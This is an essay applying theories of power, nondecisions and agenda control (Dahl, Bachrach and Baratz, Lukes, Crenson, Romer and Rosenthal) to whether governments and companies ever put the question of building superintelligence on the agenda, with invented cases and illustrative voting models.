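# Nondecisions and agenda control over whether to build advanced AI

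## Whether to build and how to build: two questions and three views of power

Officials and engineers meeting to discuss how to test advanced AI models before release can argue over which tests to run, who should run them, and how bad a result has to be before a company delays a launch. They may reach a useful agreement, but they can't conclude that nobody should build the models, because that option isn't on the agenda. Political scientists have terms for this sort of situation. Agenda control is the ability to determine which options a deciding body may choose among, or in what order. A nondecision is, roughly, a decision that stifles a challenge, usually before anyone has to rule on it. In AI, both ideas bear especially on whether anyone should build superintelligence at all.

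None of this makes the testing meeting suspicious. A panel that certifies aircraft engines assumes there will be aircraft, and this wrongs nobody. Whether an exclusion is improper depends on facts outside the meeting: whether somebody wanted the larger question heard, whether they had anywhere else to raise it, and who or what stopped them.

### The three questions

Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all domains. Since September 2026, the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" more broadly, as its name for AI of every kind. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

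*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, sets a higher bar for superintelligence, reserving the word for systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". According to the paper, the looser term AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no clear threshold because abilities arrive unevenly. The paper treats superintelligence as a clearer threshold, but a similar problem could arise there. If companies reach superintelligence through a series of gradually better frontier models, there may be no point at which anyone decides whether to build it, and the question could go unasked without anyone having suppressed it.

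People tend to conflate three questions about superintelligence: whether anyone should build it, when or under what conditions they should, and how they should, meaning with which safeguards and under whose oversight. A person can have firm opinions about safeguards without having any view on whether superintelligence should exist.

Conditions on building are hard to classify. The question of whether to build is best taken to include both a flat no and any "not until" whose condition might never be met. "Not until someone can show that people can control it" qualifies, because perhaps nobody will ever show that, and then superintelligence would never be built. "Not until the spring, when the tests are finished" is a timetable, which belongs under the question of how to build.

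*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a possible US government-led project, shows how hard it can be to separate whether to build from how to build. It recommends that the project's leaders keep the option of abandoning the goal of building AGI quickly if they receive compelling evidence that they cannot do so safely, and that they prepare for an emergency pause and for diplomacy with adversaries. These measures go well beyond a testing rule. But the leaders of a project to build AGI hold the option, the evidence has to persuade them, and they would give up only the goal of building it quickly, so they could still build it slowly.

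Rules about how to build AI can also determine whether it gets built. A safety standard that no system can meet is effectively a ban, and someone who wants a ban may prefer to argue for the standard. An agenda that mentions only safety is therefore weak evidence by itself that no participant could address whether to build.

### Dahl, his critics and Lukes

The theory grew out of a dispute over who ran American cities. In the 1950s, the sociologist C. Wright Mills described an elite that dominated the country, and another sociologist, Floyd Hunter, described one that dominated a city of half a million people. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, objected that neither had tested the claim against a range of specific cases. In Dahl's own view, people have power over others to the extent that they can get them to act differently than they otherwise would.

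To find out who had such power in New Haven, Connecticut, Dahl studied decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. As Lukes (2005) recounts in *Power*, Dahl noted for each decision who had initiated the alternative that won, who had vetoed someone else's, and who had proposed something and lost. He tabulated these as successes and defeats, and counted the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. Different people were most influential in different areas, and no single elite dominated all three. A strength of the method is that it would have found an elite in a city where the same few people won everything.

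Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz agreed with much of Dahl's criticism of the sociologists, but they also criticized Dahl. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz 1962) reexamined one of his findings about New Haven, where Mayor Richard Lee had a Citizens Action Commission that neither initiated proposals nor vetoed the mayor's. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz answered that it might as plausibly be evidence that the commission was so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would find worth quarrelling with. Dahl himself had remarked on how skilled Lee was at estimating what the commission would support. Counting wins and losses can't settle which interpretation is right, because the count would be the same under both.

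Bachrach and Baratz used "the second face of power" for the power people exercise away from the table, by confining decisions to issues that are safe for the powerful. A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they wrote that people do this by manipulating a community's dominant values and myths, and its political institutions and procedures. Stone (2006) describes their position as a third way, neither elitist, like the sociologists', nor pluralist, like Dahl's.

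The second face of power builds on a phrase from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1960 that organization is "the mobilization of bias". The mobilization of bias is the set of prevailing values, rules and procedures that favour some issues and groups over others. "Some issues are organized into politics," he wrote, "while others are organized out." Every organization leaves things out, and Bachrach and Baratz allowed that the bias often benefits a clear majority, as opponents of the Vietnam War had discovered. Finding a bias in the rules is therefore not enough to show that a minority is getting its way against the majority.

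The social theorist Steven Lukes, in a book first published in 1974 and revised in 2005 and 2021, argued that Bachrach and Baratz had missed a third dimension of power. They held that if a researcher can find no conflict, open or hidden, people must be presumed to agree. Lukes replied that the most effective use of power may be to prevent conflict from arising, by shaping what people perceive, believe and want so that they have no grievance to report. People subject to this kind of power accept the existing order because they can imagine no alternative, see it as natural and unchangeable, or have come to value it.

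### A town with one factory

Suppose a town's only large employer is a tannery that empties its waste into the river upstream of the houses. In one year the council votes on three issues that affect the tannery: the property tax, a truck route past the school, and the hour of the morning siren. The tannery gets its way on the tax but loses on the other two. A researcher who follows Dahl counts one win and two losses, and reasonably concludes that the tannery does not run the town.

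Now suppose a councillor had drafted a motion to limit what goes into the river. The chair sent it to a committee on local industry, where the tannery's manager sits, and it never came back. Two other councillors had the same idea but kept quiet because they expected the same result. Unlike the trucks and the siren, the river was not a safe issue. None of this shows up in the votes, but a researcher who follows Bachrach and Baratz can still find it by asking people, because they have a complaint, can say what it is, and can point to the committee that stopped the motion.

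Thirty years on, nobody complains. Residents say that the river has always been brown and that without the tannery there would be no town. The researcher can find no motion and no grievance. Perhaps the residents have weighed clean water against wages and prefer the wages, in which case there is nothing to expose. Or perhaps, after three decades of being told, often by the tannery, that tanneries inevitably foul rivers, they find it hard to imagine a clean one. Their silence is consistent with both explanations, and Lukes denies that a researcher may assume the first by default.

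(The motion about the river, incidentally, was about how to run the tannery. At no stage did anyone ask whether the town should have one, and quite possibly no one wanted to.)

Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl, objected that for every event there are endlessly many things that did not happen, and that an outsider who picks out the important ones is likely to prejudice the result. Lukes accepts that anyone who alleges hidden power bears a burden of proof. They must give grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and specify how someone prevented them from doing so.

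Lukes's best worked case comes from Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution. Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring cities in Indiana that had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted on pollution in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and still dominated, waited until 1962. Crenson found that US Steel had hardly needed to intervene, because its reputation for power was enough to keep the issue off the agenda. One campaigner remembered executives who would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing one way or the other. Gary also had a strong party organization, which Crenson considered part of the explanation, so comparing the two cities could not isolate the effect of the company's reputation. He then compared interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that the pollution issue tended not to flourish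 where industry had a reputation for power.

Gary is an easy case, as Lukes more or less admits. Hardly anyone disputes that people would rather not breathe poison, at least if their jobs are safe, and Gary could be compared with a second city. With superintelligence, informed people disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe or an enormous benefit, so nobody can presume what the public would choose if asked. There is also no second Earth that handled the matter differently, so any comparison has to come from other technologies, or from other forums where someone did manage to raise the question.

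### Power through AI and power over AI

Several scholars have applied the three views to AI, but most study the power that people exercise through AI systems. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, sort the power that governments and companies gain from AI into three types derived from Lukes. Autonomous weapons add to a state's instrumental power, surveillance of its population adds to its structural power, and propaganda tailored to each citizen adds to its discursive power, which shapes what people want. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) similarly argues that search and recommendation systems shape users' beliefs and desires, and that the people who design these systems exercise power over users in this way. Bahrami (2025), in *AIgemony*, studies the dominant narratives that AI helps influential people spread. Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The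 Age of Pre-emptive Power*, propose a fourth face of power, held by whoever can use AI to forecast events and act on the forecast before anyone else reaches the point of deciding.

The most formal version is *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which models a person who takes advice from an AI system. It measures Dahl's power by how far the person complies when they would otherwise have done something else. In the model, agenda control shrinks the set of outcomes the person can still guarantee, and does so before anyone contests a particular choice. Lukes's third dimension would act on the person's utility, which represents what they want, but the paper leaves that for future work. Empirical researchers also find the shaping of wants the hardest part of the theory to identify precisely.

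All of this work takes the AI's existence as given. But a company might have great power through its models and little say over whether the world builds superintelligence, while a legislature that doesn't use AI might be able to forbid building it.

A few writers come closer to addressing that second kind of power. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, cite all three views and propose to measure how much power different groups have to shape the AI ecosystem, though they offer only a design for the index and a plan to develop it with experts. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) goes further in one respect. It includes whether building a model is the right approach at all among the judgements a project team has to make. It calls the power over such choices agenda-setting power and says that those who control resources too often hoard it. One team's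 decision not to build a piece of software doesn't settle whether anyone should build superintelligence, but the example shows that whether to build can be a routine question for a project team.

In a preface to a republication of the book, which Circus Bazaar carried in 2025, Lukes purposely declines to say what the rapid development of AI means for how to think about power. Lukes remarks only that AI empowers those with the expertise to use it, and thinks no one can make confident assertions about its impact while it is happening.

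O'Sullivan's *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025) is the nearest thing to a direct application of Lukes's views of power, although it does not use Lukes. O'Sullivan argues that each company justifies its speed by pointing to less careful rivals, and that this reasoning rules out any genuine pause or democratic deliberation. O'Sullivan also argues that once people accept AGI as inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built". The essay does not separate these two claims, which need different evidence.

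One claim, about the second face of power, is that powerful actors keep the question of whether to build out of the forums where governments and companies bargain over AI. Agendas, drafts, votes and testimony from people who tried to raise the question can support or refute it. The other claim, about the third dimension of power, is that talk of inevitability shapes what the public wants. Quotations from executives, however many, cannot establish this, because they don't show whether anyone believed them. O'Sullivan asserts both claims more than tests them, and the essay is itself an example of someone still asking the question. Either claim could be true without the other. The public might badly want a halt but have no forum in which to demand one, or a forum might be open but go unused because everyone had concluded that there was no point.

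## What counts as a nondecision

Anyone who says that someone has kept the question of whether to build superintelligence out of a forum is alleging a nondecision. The allegation is worth making only if "nondecision" is defined strictly enough to rule out false allegations. Bachrach and Baratz worked on their definition for eight years. One critic then complained that it covered nearly everything, and another noticed that it covered less than Bachrach and Baratz's own theory required.

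### From barriers to decisions

*Two Faces of Power* (1962) gave the earliest version of the idea: people have power to the extent that they create or reinforce barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts, consciously or not. This includes a chair who keeps a motion from being debated, and also a respected elder around whom people stay silent.

A year later, Bachrach and Baratz described nondecision-making as a situation rather than an act. It exists, they wrote, when dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations and the instruments of force, alone or together, keep grievances from growing into issues that call for a decision. They distinguished this from deciding not to act, because the mobilization of bias alone may keep an issue latent. They granted that nobody can see a nondecision, and told researchers to look instead at the latent issue and the bias bearing on it.

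Bachrach and Baratz gave the example of Springdale, the name two sociologists had given to a small town they studied. Its school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it decided everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. Bachrach and Baratz said explicitly that this silence did not result from anyone else's decision about those grievances.

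*Power and Poverty*, which Bachrach and Baratz published in 1970, defines a nondecision, in the passage Lukes quotes, as a decision that results in the "suppression or thwarting of a latent or manifest challenge" to something the decision-maker values or has an interest in. This definition makes nondecisions events, which was the book's answer to critics who asked how anyone could establish that a non-event had taken place. The suppression can happen before anyone voices the demand, or as late as when officials carry out a policy already adopted. The book also requires a conflict, so there can be no nondecision unless someone has a grievance, open or hidden.

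The 1970 definition was meaningfully stricter, because it gave researchers someone to look for. Under it, someone makes a nondecision on a particular occasion, and often someone else witnesses it. The Springdale administrators probably no longer count as an example, since nobody had decided anything about them.

But the same book loosened the definition again a few pages later. The decision need not concern the particular issue, and the people who make it may not know they have challengers, because simply supporting the established political process tends to protect those who dominate it. Lukes remarks that an unconscious decision looks like a contradiction. This looser definition would also count every agenda a clerk draws up in the usual way as a nondecision.

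### Refusals, silences and luck

A parliament that debates a ban on some technology and votes it down has refused the ban openly. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, Wolfinger (1971) pointed out that the 1970 wording does not exclude such cases, because defeating a challenge also thwarts it. Every win for the decision-maker would then be a nondecision, and Wolfinger called the concept "so protean as to lose all utility". The complaint is fair, but a simple repair is to count only challenges that somebody stopped by means other than deciding them.

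Inaction is harder to classify. A council may leave a petition unanswered because it has no money, because the clerk lost the petition, or because it wants the petitioners to give up. Lukes argues that a failure to act can be an exercise of power where acting was a real possibility and would have had definite consequences. On that view, failing to act on a demand counts as a nondecision if the person responsible could have let it through and stopped it by not acting. Doing nothing about a subject isn't enough, since that is true of everyone on nearly all subjects.

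An issue that nobody has raised, even privately, cannot be a nondecision in the 1970 sense, which requires a challenge for someone to suppress. Lukes's third dimension of power might still explain the silence, but that is a claim about how people came to have their preferences, and minutes and agendas won't settle it.

An anticipated reaction is a demand that someone keeps to themselves because they expect it to fail or bring punishment. *Two Faces of Power* describes a professor who privately resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting, but then says nothing there. The article suggests that the professor may have feared looking disloyal, expected to be alone in objecting, or concluded that the institution would permanently shelve any proposal.

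These reasons have different implications, though an observer in the room would see the same silence each time. Fear of looking disloyal suggests that somebody punishes dissent. An expectation that the proposal would be shelved suggests a procedure that keeps proposals from reaching a decision. But a professor who expects to be outvoted may simply have judged the colleagues' opinions correctly, in which case the silence saved time.

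The expectation can also be wrong. In a 1963 footnote, Bachrach and Baratz noted that people sometimes give way to what they think another person wants, then learn that they misread the preference or that the other person never meant to punish anyone. They also drew on the political scientist Carl Friedrich's point that anticipation can mislead an observer about who has power. If a president sends Congress only bills it will like, all of them may pass without the president having any power over Congress.

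Powerful people sometimes keep quiet too. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle in which most of the businessmen the researcher had identified as the city's most influential people favoured a law restricting compulsory union membership. They were afraid to say so in public, and the measure lost.

Evidence can sometimes settle what an official was anticipating. Bachrach and Baratz had suggested that Mayor Lee of New Haven might have proposed only what the Citizens Action Commission would accept. Wolfinger, who had watched Lee at work, reported that he was constantly concerned with the next election, and that by the early 1960s the commission was reputed to be under his control. Lee doesn't seem to have been timid about urban renewal, either. On one measure from 1966, New Haven's programme came to about $790 a head, against an average of about $54 for all cities. Lee may still have quietly deferred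 to the commission on some particular point, but this evidence makes the suggestion less likely, and interviews or archival research could add more.

Finally, some people get what they want even though nobody has blocked anything for them. The political scientists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding call this luck, and distinguish it from power. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) reports that Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. Suppose the chance that a government will leave superintelligence legal is 95 per cent if a company does nothing, and 97 per cent if the company lobbies. The company's luck is 0.95 and its decisiveness is 0.02. A campaign group that could raise the chance of a ban from 5 per cent to 12 per cent is much less lucky than the company, at 0.05, but more decisive,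 at 0.07. For Barry, power depends on how much opposition an actor could overcome, which neither luck nor decisiveness measures directly.

Dowding adds that luck can be systematic, meaning that whoever occupies a certain position in society tends to do well. Dowding considers it a fallacy to infer from one group's powerlessness that another group must be holding it down. Large groups often fail to organize because each member would rather someone else did the work. Challenging the favoured group shows whether it is powerful or just lucky, because only a powerful group can respond.

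Lukes and Haglund reply that when outcomes match a group's interests year after year, more than chance is involved. They say the power of capitalists varies with institutions that people chose, as a comparison of Scandinavia with other countries shows. They also argue that the powerful may create the obstacles that keep others from organizing. For instance, American employers face only mild penalties when they break the laws that protect workers who form unions.

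That last point is right, and it means a researcher needs evidence of an act, such as an employer sacking the organizers. Without such an act, the fact that employers benefited from the workers' failure to organize is not evidence of a nondecision. The same holds for AI companies that benefit because nobody in a country has organized against superintelligence.

### Countless things do not happen

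Polsby, Merelman and Wolfinger doubted that research on nondecisions could be done at all. In 1968, Merelman, in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, gave Bachrach, Baratz and their allies the name "neo-elitists", on the view that they were propping up a theory which the pluralists had already knocked over. The three critics' arguments fit together as follows:

1. Countless things fail to happen in any community, and nobody can study them all.
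2. A researcher therefore has to pick some of them as significant.
3. If the researcher picks outcomes that people there pursued and did not get, the ordinary study of decisions has a reasonable chance of finding them, and the notion of a nondecision adds nothing.
4. If the researcher picks outcomes that nobody there pursued, the choice rests on a theory about what those people would want if left to themselves.
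5. When people fail to behave as the theory predicts, either somebody exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and their behaviour doesn't show which.

A claim of suppression is therefore either unnecessary or impossible to refute. Polsby supplied most of the first four steps of the argument, and Wolfinger supplied the fifth. Merelman made the general point about refutation, citing Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable.

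The first two premises are true but prove little, since a researcher who studies decisions also has to choose which ones to study. Dahl chose three areas out of everything New Haven's government did. The third premise is weaker than it looks. Dahl held that a political issue hardly exists until it commands the attention of a significant part of the politically active minority, and he concluded that any dissatisfied group could find a spokesman in that minority. As Lukes observes, Dahl reached this conclusion by studying groups that had gained access to the political system, and never examined a failed attempt. People explicitly pursued a motion that was left in a committee secretary's tray, but a study of the issues that the politically active had noticed might well miss it.

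The fourth and fifth premises are serious, but they are a bigger problem for Lukes than for Bachrach and Baratz, who required an actual grievance. Lukes answers that power may have been exercised even if this is hard to show. That is logically correct, but it leaves the charge unproved, which is what Wolfinger was complaining about.

Bachrach and Baratz studied Baltimore to show that nondecisions could be researched, but the study did little to help their case. They counted conservative appointments to city boards as nondecisions. Wolfinger noted that they also counted liberal majorities on the city's task forces, and even the main business association's warm support for racial integration, because it helped keep middle-class and militant Black residents divided. Each interpretation may be defensible on its own, but together they make it hard to imagine anything the city's leaders could have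 done that would not have counted. Even Lukes found the study thin, though his objection was that it considered only individual decisions and left out the inertia of institutions.

Wolfinger also held that much of the necessary data is unobtainable. Some sympathetic readers agree. *Bias In Agenda-Setting* (Hayes, 2014), a guide for students of public policy, calls the 1970 definition a conceptual breakthrough but says that we will probably never know, from objective and accurate data, why one issue reached the agenda and another did not. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because sometimes there is a letter that shows the reason.

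Debnam (1975) raised a different objection in *Nondecisions and Power*, that the term conflated covert control, in which someone deliberately keeps a matter from being heard, with the general mobilization of bias, which need not favour whoever is in charge. For example, a rule that every motion must have ten sponsors may frustrate the chair's friends as often as the chair's enemies. The 1970 definition of a nondecision as the defeat of a challenge to the decision-maker left out bias that works against the decision-maker, even though the mobilization of bias includes it. Debnam also argued that the concept required nothing beyond the ordinary analysis of decisions.

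In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz (1975) replied that Debnam had contradicted himself by claiming both that ordinary methods could observe nondecisions and that nondecisions were non-events nobody could observe. They also made a concession to Lukes, suspecting that their idea of an interest was too narrow for cases in which no one seems to dissent. They did not need to resist Debnam's remark about ordinary methods, because if a nondecision is a decision, researchers can study it as they study other decisions. The distinctive part is knowing to look in places like the secretary's tray.

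### Thirteen years in Gary

Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) is the best answer to the claim that researchers pick their non-events to suit a theory. Crenson did not have to invent the event missing in Gary, because neighbouring East Chicago had passed its clean-air ordinance thirteen years before Gary did. According to Lukes, Crenson also showed, before comparing the two cities, that differences in pollution levels or in who lived in a city could not by themselves explain why some cities acted and others delayed.

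US Steel's reputation kept air pollution off Gary's agenda only for a time. The issue reached the agenda largely because the state or federal government was threatening to act. Even then, according to Crenson, the company influenced the ordinance's contents without taking any action.

Crenson found further reasons for the delay through interviews in 51 cities. Clean air benefits everyone a little, but a few firms bear the cost, so it attracts strong opposition and weak support. Party machines had little interest in the issue because they trade in specific favours. Air pollution also tended to lose attention where business development was the main topic, which is evidence against the pluralist assumption that issues rise and fall independently.

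A strong political party generally held the pollution issue back, but where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances because the issue gave the party something to bargain with. Gary doesn't fit this exception well, since it had both a strong party and a dominant company but still waited until 1962 to act.

Critics found other weaknesses. Debnam admired Crenson's ingenuity but objected that the 51 cities had become "little more than statistical artifacts", so the study revealed hardly anything about politics inside any one community. Dowding attributes the difference between Gary and East Chicago to ordinary, unsystematic luck. East Chicago had an unusually able lawyer in public office, and Gary later acquired a persistent campaigner who suffered from a respiratory disease. On this account, the citizens' main obstacle was the difficulty of organizing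 a large group. *Rational choice and community power structures*, by Dowding, Dunleavy and colleagues, says that both pluralists and their radical critics have ignored this difficulty.

Lukes's assumption that Gary's residents would have preferred clean air depends on their jobs being safe. One company had built the town, so they had more reason than most to fear losing their jobs. Some residents may have stayed silent because they knowingly accepted dirty air in exchange for work.

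Crenson treated a reputation for power as a cause of silence, whereas Hunter had used it as evidence of power. The pluralists had discredited Hunter's method of asking people who is powerful because a reputation for power does not guarantee control. That objection does not apply to Crenson, because councillors who believe that a company can ruin them may keep quiet even if it can't. But his method does need some check on where the belief came from. Merelman suggested looking at past and present demonstrations of power, as the least fallible guide to what people now anticipate.

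### Four conditions

Each side in this dispute was right about something. A usable test for a nondecision can be put together from what survives, although none of these writers proposed it as a set:

1. There was a demand. Somebody wanted the question decided, and a document or testimony shows it. This comes from Bachrach and Baratz's insistence on a grievance, and it disposes of Polsby's countless non-events, because very few of them had anyone asking for them.
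2. An act or a rule stopped the demand by some means other than deciding it. The act comes from the 1970 definition and the rule from the older idea of a mobilization of bias. The last clause meets Wolfinger's complaint that every victory would qualify.
3. The demand threatened an identifiable actor, who performed the act, prompted it, or keeps the rule in place. Without such a link, an actor who benefits has only been lucky in Dowding's sense.
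4. A comparison shows that the forum could have heard the demand. Another city heard it, say, or the same body took up a similar question the year before. This is Crenson's contribution, and it gives evidence for what Lukes calls the relevant counterfactual, the claim about what people would otherwise have done.

The test does not require a guilty mind. Lukes thinks people can exercise power without knowing its effects, as long as they could have found out. A drug company that never checked whether its product was dangerous is responsible for the harm it causes, but cigarette makers were not exercising that kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful. A committee chair who has never asked what a standing rule keeps off the agenda may likewise be responsible for those exclusions, if asking would have been easy.

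The fourth condition is demanding, and for superintelligence it may often be impossible to meet, because a novel question has no record of being heard anywhere. The verdict should then be "not shown", which does not establish that the forum was open.

Gary only partly meets these conditions. It had campaigners, a threatened company and East Chicago for comparison, but for much of the period US Steel took no action, and no one has identified a rule that would count instead. The most famous study of nondecisions therefore seems to be largely a study of anticipated reactions. It seems better to keep the two concepts separate than to stretch the second condition to cover executives who nodded sympathetically and did nothing. A nondecision can be documented from what someone did, but an anticipated reaction needs testimony from the person who stayed silent and some evidence of what taught them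 to expect the worst.

### Four invented cases

A regulator spends a year writing rules for testing frontier AI. The rules cover incident reports and outside audits but do not mention a ban on superintelligence, because nobody in the office thought of one and nobody outside suggested it. The companies like this result, but they got it by luck, and the case fails the first condition. If two hundred people had written in asking for a ban, and the mailroom had returned their letters under a rule about the agency's remit, the case would meet the first condition. The researcher would then want to know who wrote the rule and whether similar letters on other subjects got through.

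In a second country, a minister receives a paper with prohibition as one of three options. Advisers argue about prohibition for an afternoon, and the minister rejects it, giving reasons. The demand was real and the companies had a lot at stake, but the second condition is not met because the minister decided the question. A supporter of the ban may think the reasons were terrible, or that the companies had too much influence over the minister and advisers. Dahl's method of counting wins and losses suits that sort of complaint.

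Suppose an official puts "whether to permit the development of superintelligence" on the draft agenda for a meeting of ministers. An AI company calls to say that it will cancel a data centre planned for one minister's home region if the item stays. The official deletes the item. This case has a demand, an act that stopped it, and a company that prompted the act because the demand threatened its interests. The case is complete if there is also evidence that the ministers could have considered the item, for example if they had considered a moratorium on another technology the previous spring. If they have never had authority over such matters, the official might have had to remove the item anyway, and the call would be weaker evidence of a nondecision.

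By the standards that Bachrach and Baratz set in 1963, the company's call was an exercise of power only if the official understood what the company wanted, believed the threat, and minded losing the data centre more than losing the agenda item. If the company would have cancelled the project anyway on hearing that a ban was under discussion, it was giving the official accurate information about a consequence of that discussion. The deletion would still be a nondecision, because the official kept ministers from considering the matter, but the call would look less like coercion.

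The last case is an adviser who privately thinks the government should consider not building superintelligence at all, but never says so. The adviser later explains that everyone in the room took development for granted and the suggestion would have looked naive. As with the professor at the faculty meeting, there was a covert demand that an interview can bring out, but no one acted to stop it, so on this evidence the adviser's silence is an anticipated reaction. It would be more than that if the adviser's predecessor had made the same suggestion and lost the post a week later, particularly if a company that stood to lose had asked for the removal. The minister may also have been wondering about the same question for months and waiting for somebody else to raise it.

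## What happens when an option is left off the menu

The official who deleted a ban on superintelligence from the ministers' agenda may not have changed the law, because the ministers might have rejected the ban anyway. The four conditions help a researcher establish that somebody excluded a question, but not that the exclusion changed the outcome. Simple voting models can help establish whether it did, at least for a body whose members' preferences are known. The numbers in the models below are illustrative and are not estimates of what any real legislature or public thinks.

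### A gate and a final offer

In a hypothetical country, the strictness of limits on frontier AI is measured from 0 (no limits) to 10 (prohibition). The current rules are at 1. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues wanting stricter limits as laxer ones, wants 6. Bills reach the floor only through a committee, whose chair wants 2. Everyone prefers a result closer to their own ideal, whether it is stricter or laxer than that ideal.

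If members could propose any number, they would end up at 6, because 6 beats every other number in a head-to-head majority vote. For instance, everyone who wants more than 5 would vote for 6 over 4.

In 1983, the economists Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed gatekeeping by committees that can keep a bill off the floor but may not be able to protect it from amendment once it gets there. The chair in the example expects members to amend any bill to 6, which is four points from what the chair wants. The present limits of 1 are only one point away, so the chair blocks any bill and the limits stay where they are. The chair and the median member would both prefer 2 to 1, but the chair can't trust the members to leave a bill at 2 unamended.

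A chair who can make a single final offer does better. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) models an "agenda setter" who alone can put a proposal to the voters, who must accept it or keep what they have. Here the chair offers 2. The median member wants 6 but votes for 2 because it is closer to 6 than the only alternative, 1. The bill passes with the votes of everyone whose ideal is above 1.5. Rejecting the offer would not get the median member 6, because only the chair can propose it.

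Without the chair's power over the agenda, the limits would have gone to 6. A researcher who counted wins and losses would miss this and record a win for stricter limits, because the legislature tightened the rules and any company that lobbied for no change lost. Agenda control can produce a small concession, so an industry's defeat on a modest bill is weak evidence that it has no influence over which bills get proposed.

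The chair's exact powers matter a good deal:

| What the chair can do | Resulting limits |
|---|---|
| Nothing special, and members amend freely | 6 |
| Keep bills off the floor, but not prevent amendments | 1 |
| Veto a finished bill | Just under 3 |
| Make one final offer | 2 |

With a veto, the chair would accept any bill closer to 2 than the present rules are, so members could pass one almost at 3. The chair would then be slightly better off than with the gate shut, and the median member much better off. *Gatekeeping*, a paper that compares the two powers, finds that a gate is generally inferior to a veto in the same hands. The paper treats it as a puzzle that any organisation would give someone a gate. Perhaps a busy organisation just wants someone to throw out hopeless bills, and puts up with losing a few good ones.

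Real gatekeepers can also rarely block proposals as completely as the one in the model. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987) points out that the US House of Representatives has explicit procedures for weakening its committees' monopoly over what reaches the floor. It attributes committee power to the rules on proposing, amending and especially vetoing. Before treating a committee's inaction as final, a researcher should therefore check whether members could have bypassed the committee but didn't.

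People who want strict rules can use agenda control too. The setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model is something like a school superintendent who wants the largest budget that voters will approve. If they reject the proposal, spending falls back to a level set by law. In Oregon, for example, that level depended on what the district had spent in 1916. The worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget the setter can get them to approve.

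Very lax present rules help a campaigner for prohibition who can make the final offer. Suppose the campaigner wants 10. If the present rules stand at 1, the median member will accept 10, because it is four points too strict while the present rules are five points too lax. If the present rules stand at 4, the most the campaigner can get is 8.

Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote and a setter who knows what the voters want. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) lets the setter propose again after each vote and assumes that voters anticipate the later proposals. If preferences meet a condition the paper calls manipulability, the setter always gets their favourite outcome, whatever the starting policy. The condition holds where policies can vary in many ways. It fails on the simple scale used here, since a chair who wanted 0 could never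 get a majority to move there from 1. Actual AI laws combine testing, liability, subsidies, chips and much else, so a chair who keeps making proposals may have more power than the scale suggests.

### Three options, then two

Whether to build superintelligence doesn't fit comfortably on a scale of strictness, so consider three separate options instead. A country can build under present rules (B), build under stricter rules (R), or not build until someone has shown that it is safe (N). Here are two imaginary electorates:

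| Ranking, best to worst | First electorate | Second electorate |
|---|---|---|
| N, R, B | 45% | 55% |
| R, B, N | 30% | 25% |
| B, R, N | 25% | 20% |

In the first electorate, R beats B by 75 to 25 and N by 55 to 45. If somebody strikes N from the ballot, R still wins. N's supporters are the largest group and can fairly complain that they weren't heard, but they would have lost anyway.

In the second electorate, N beats each of its rivals by 55 to 45. If N is left off the menu, R wins, beating B by 80 to 20.

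On the shortened ballots, stricter rules win by 75 to 25 in one country and by 80 to 20 in the other. Both results look like strong public support for regulation. Someone who saw only these ballots could not tell that a majority in the second country wanted something else, and the margin is actually larger in that country, where the exclusion mattered.

All this assumes that voters compare the options two at a time. Suppose instead that each person names one favourite and the option with the most votes wins. N would then win in the first electorate with 45 per cent, even though the other 55 per cent rank it last. Leaving N off the menu would change the outcome, arguably for the better, since a majority prefers R to N. Anyone who claims that an exclusion thwarted the majority therefore has to specify a voting rule as well as the voters' preferences.

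The order of the votes can matter too. Some people whose first choice is to build under present rules (B) might prefer no superintelligence (N) to strict licensing (R), because they think licensing would hand superintelligence to two or three giant companies. Suppose that in a third electorate these people make up 25 per cent and rank the options B, N, R, while 40 per cent rank them N, R, B and 35 per cent R, B, N. Then N beats R by 65 to 35, R beats B by 75 to 25, and B beats N by 60 to 40. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third wins. The chair could therefore get any of the three by choosing which to hold back, without excluding any.

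Leaving out an option doesn't prove that the outcome changed. To show that it did, someone has to find out how people rank the missing option against the others, and they can't learn that from a consultation that omits it.

### What companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about a thousand American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company wanted to explore how democratic processes could influence AI development. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. The organisers turned the most widely accepted statements into a "constitution" and trained a model to follow it.

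*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers gave them 21 examples of suitable statements, all about how the AI should behave. One was that the AI should not act in a way that might threaten humanity, so participants could vote on the danger that worries opponents of superintelligence, but only as a question of how the chatbot should behave.

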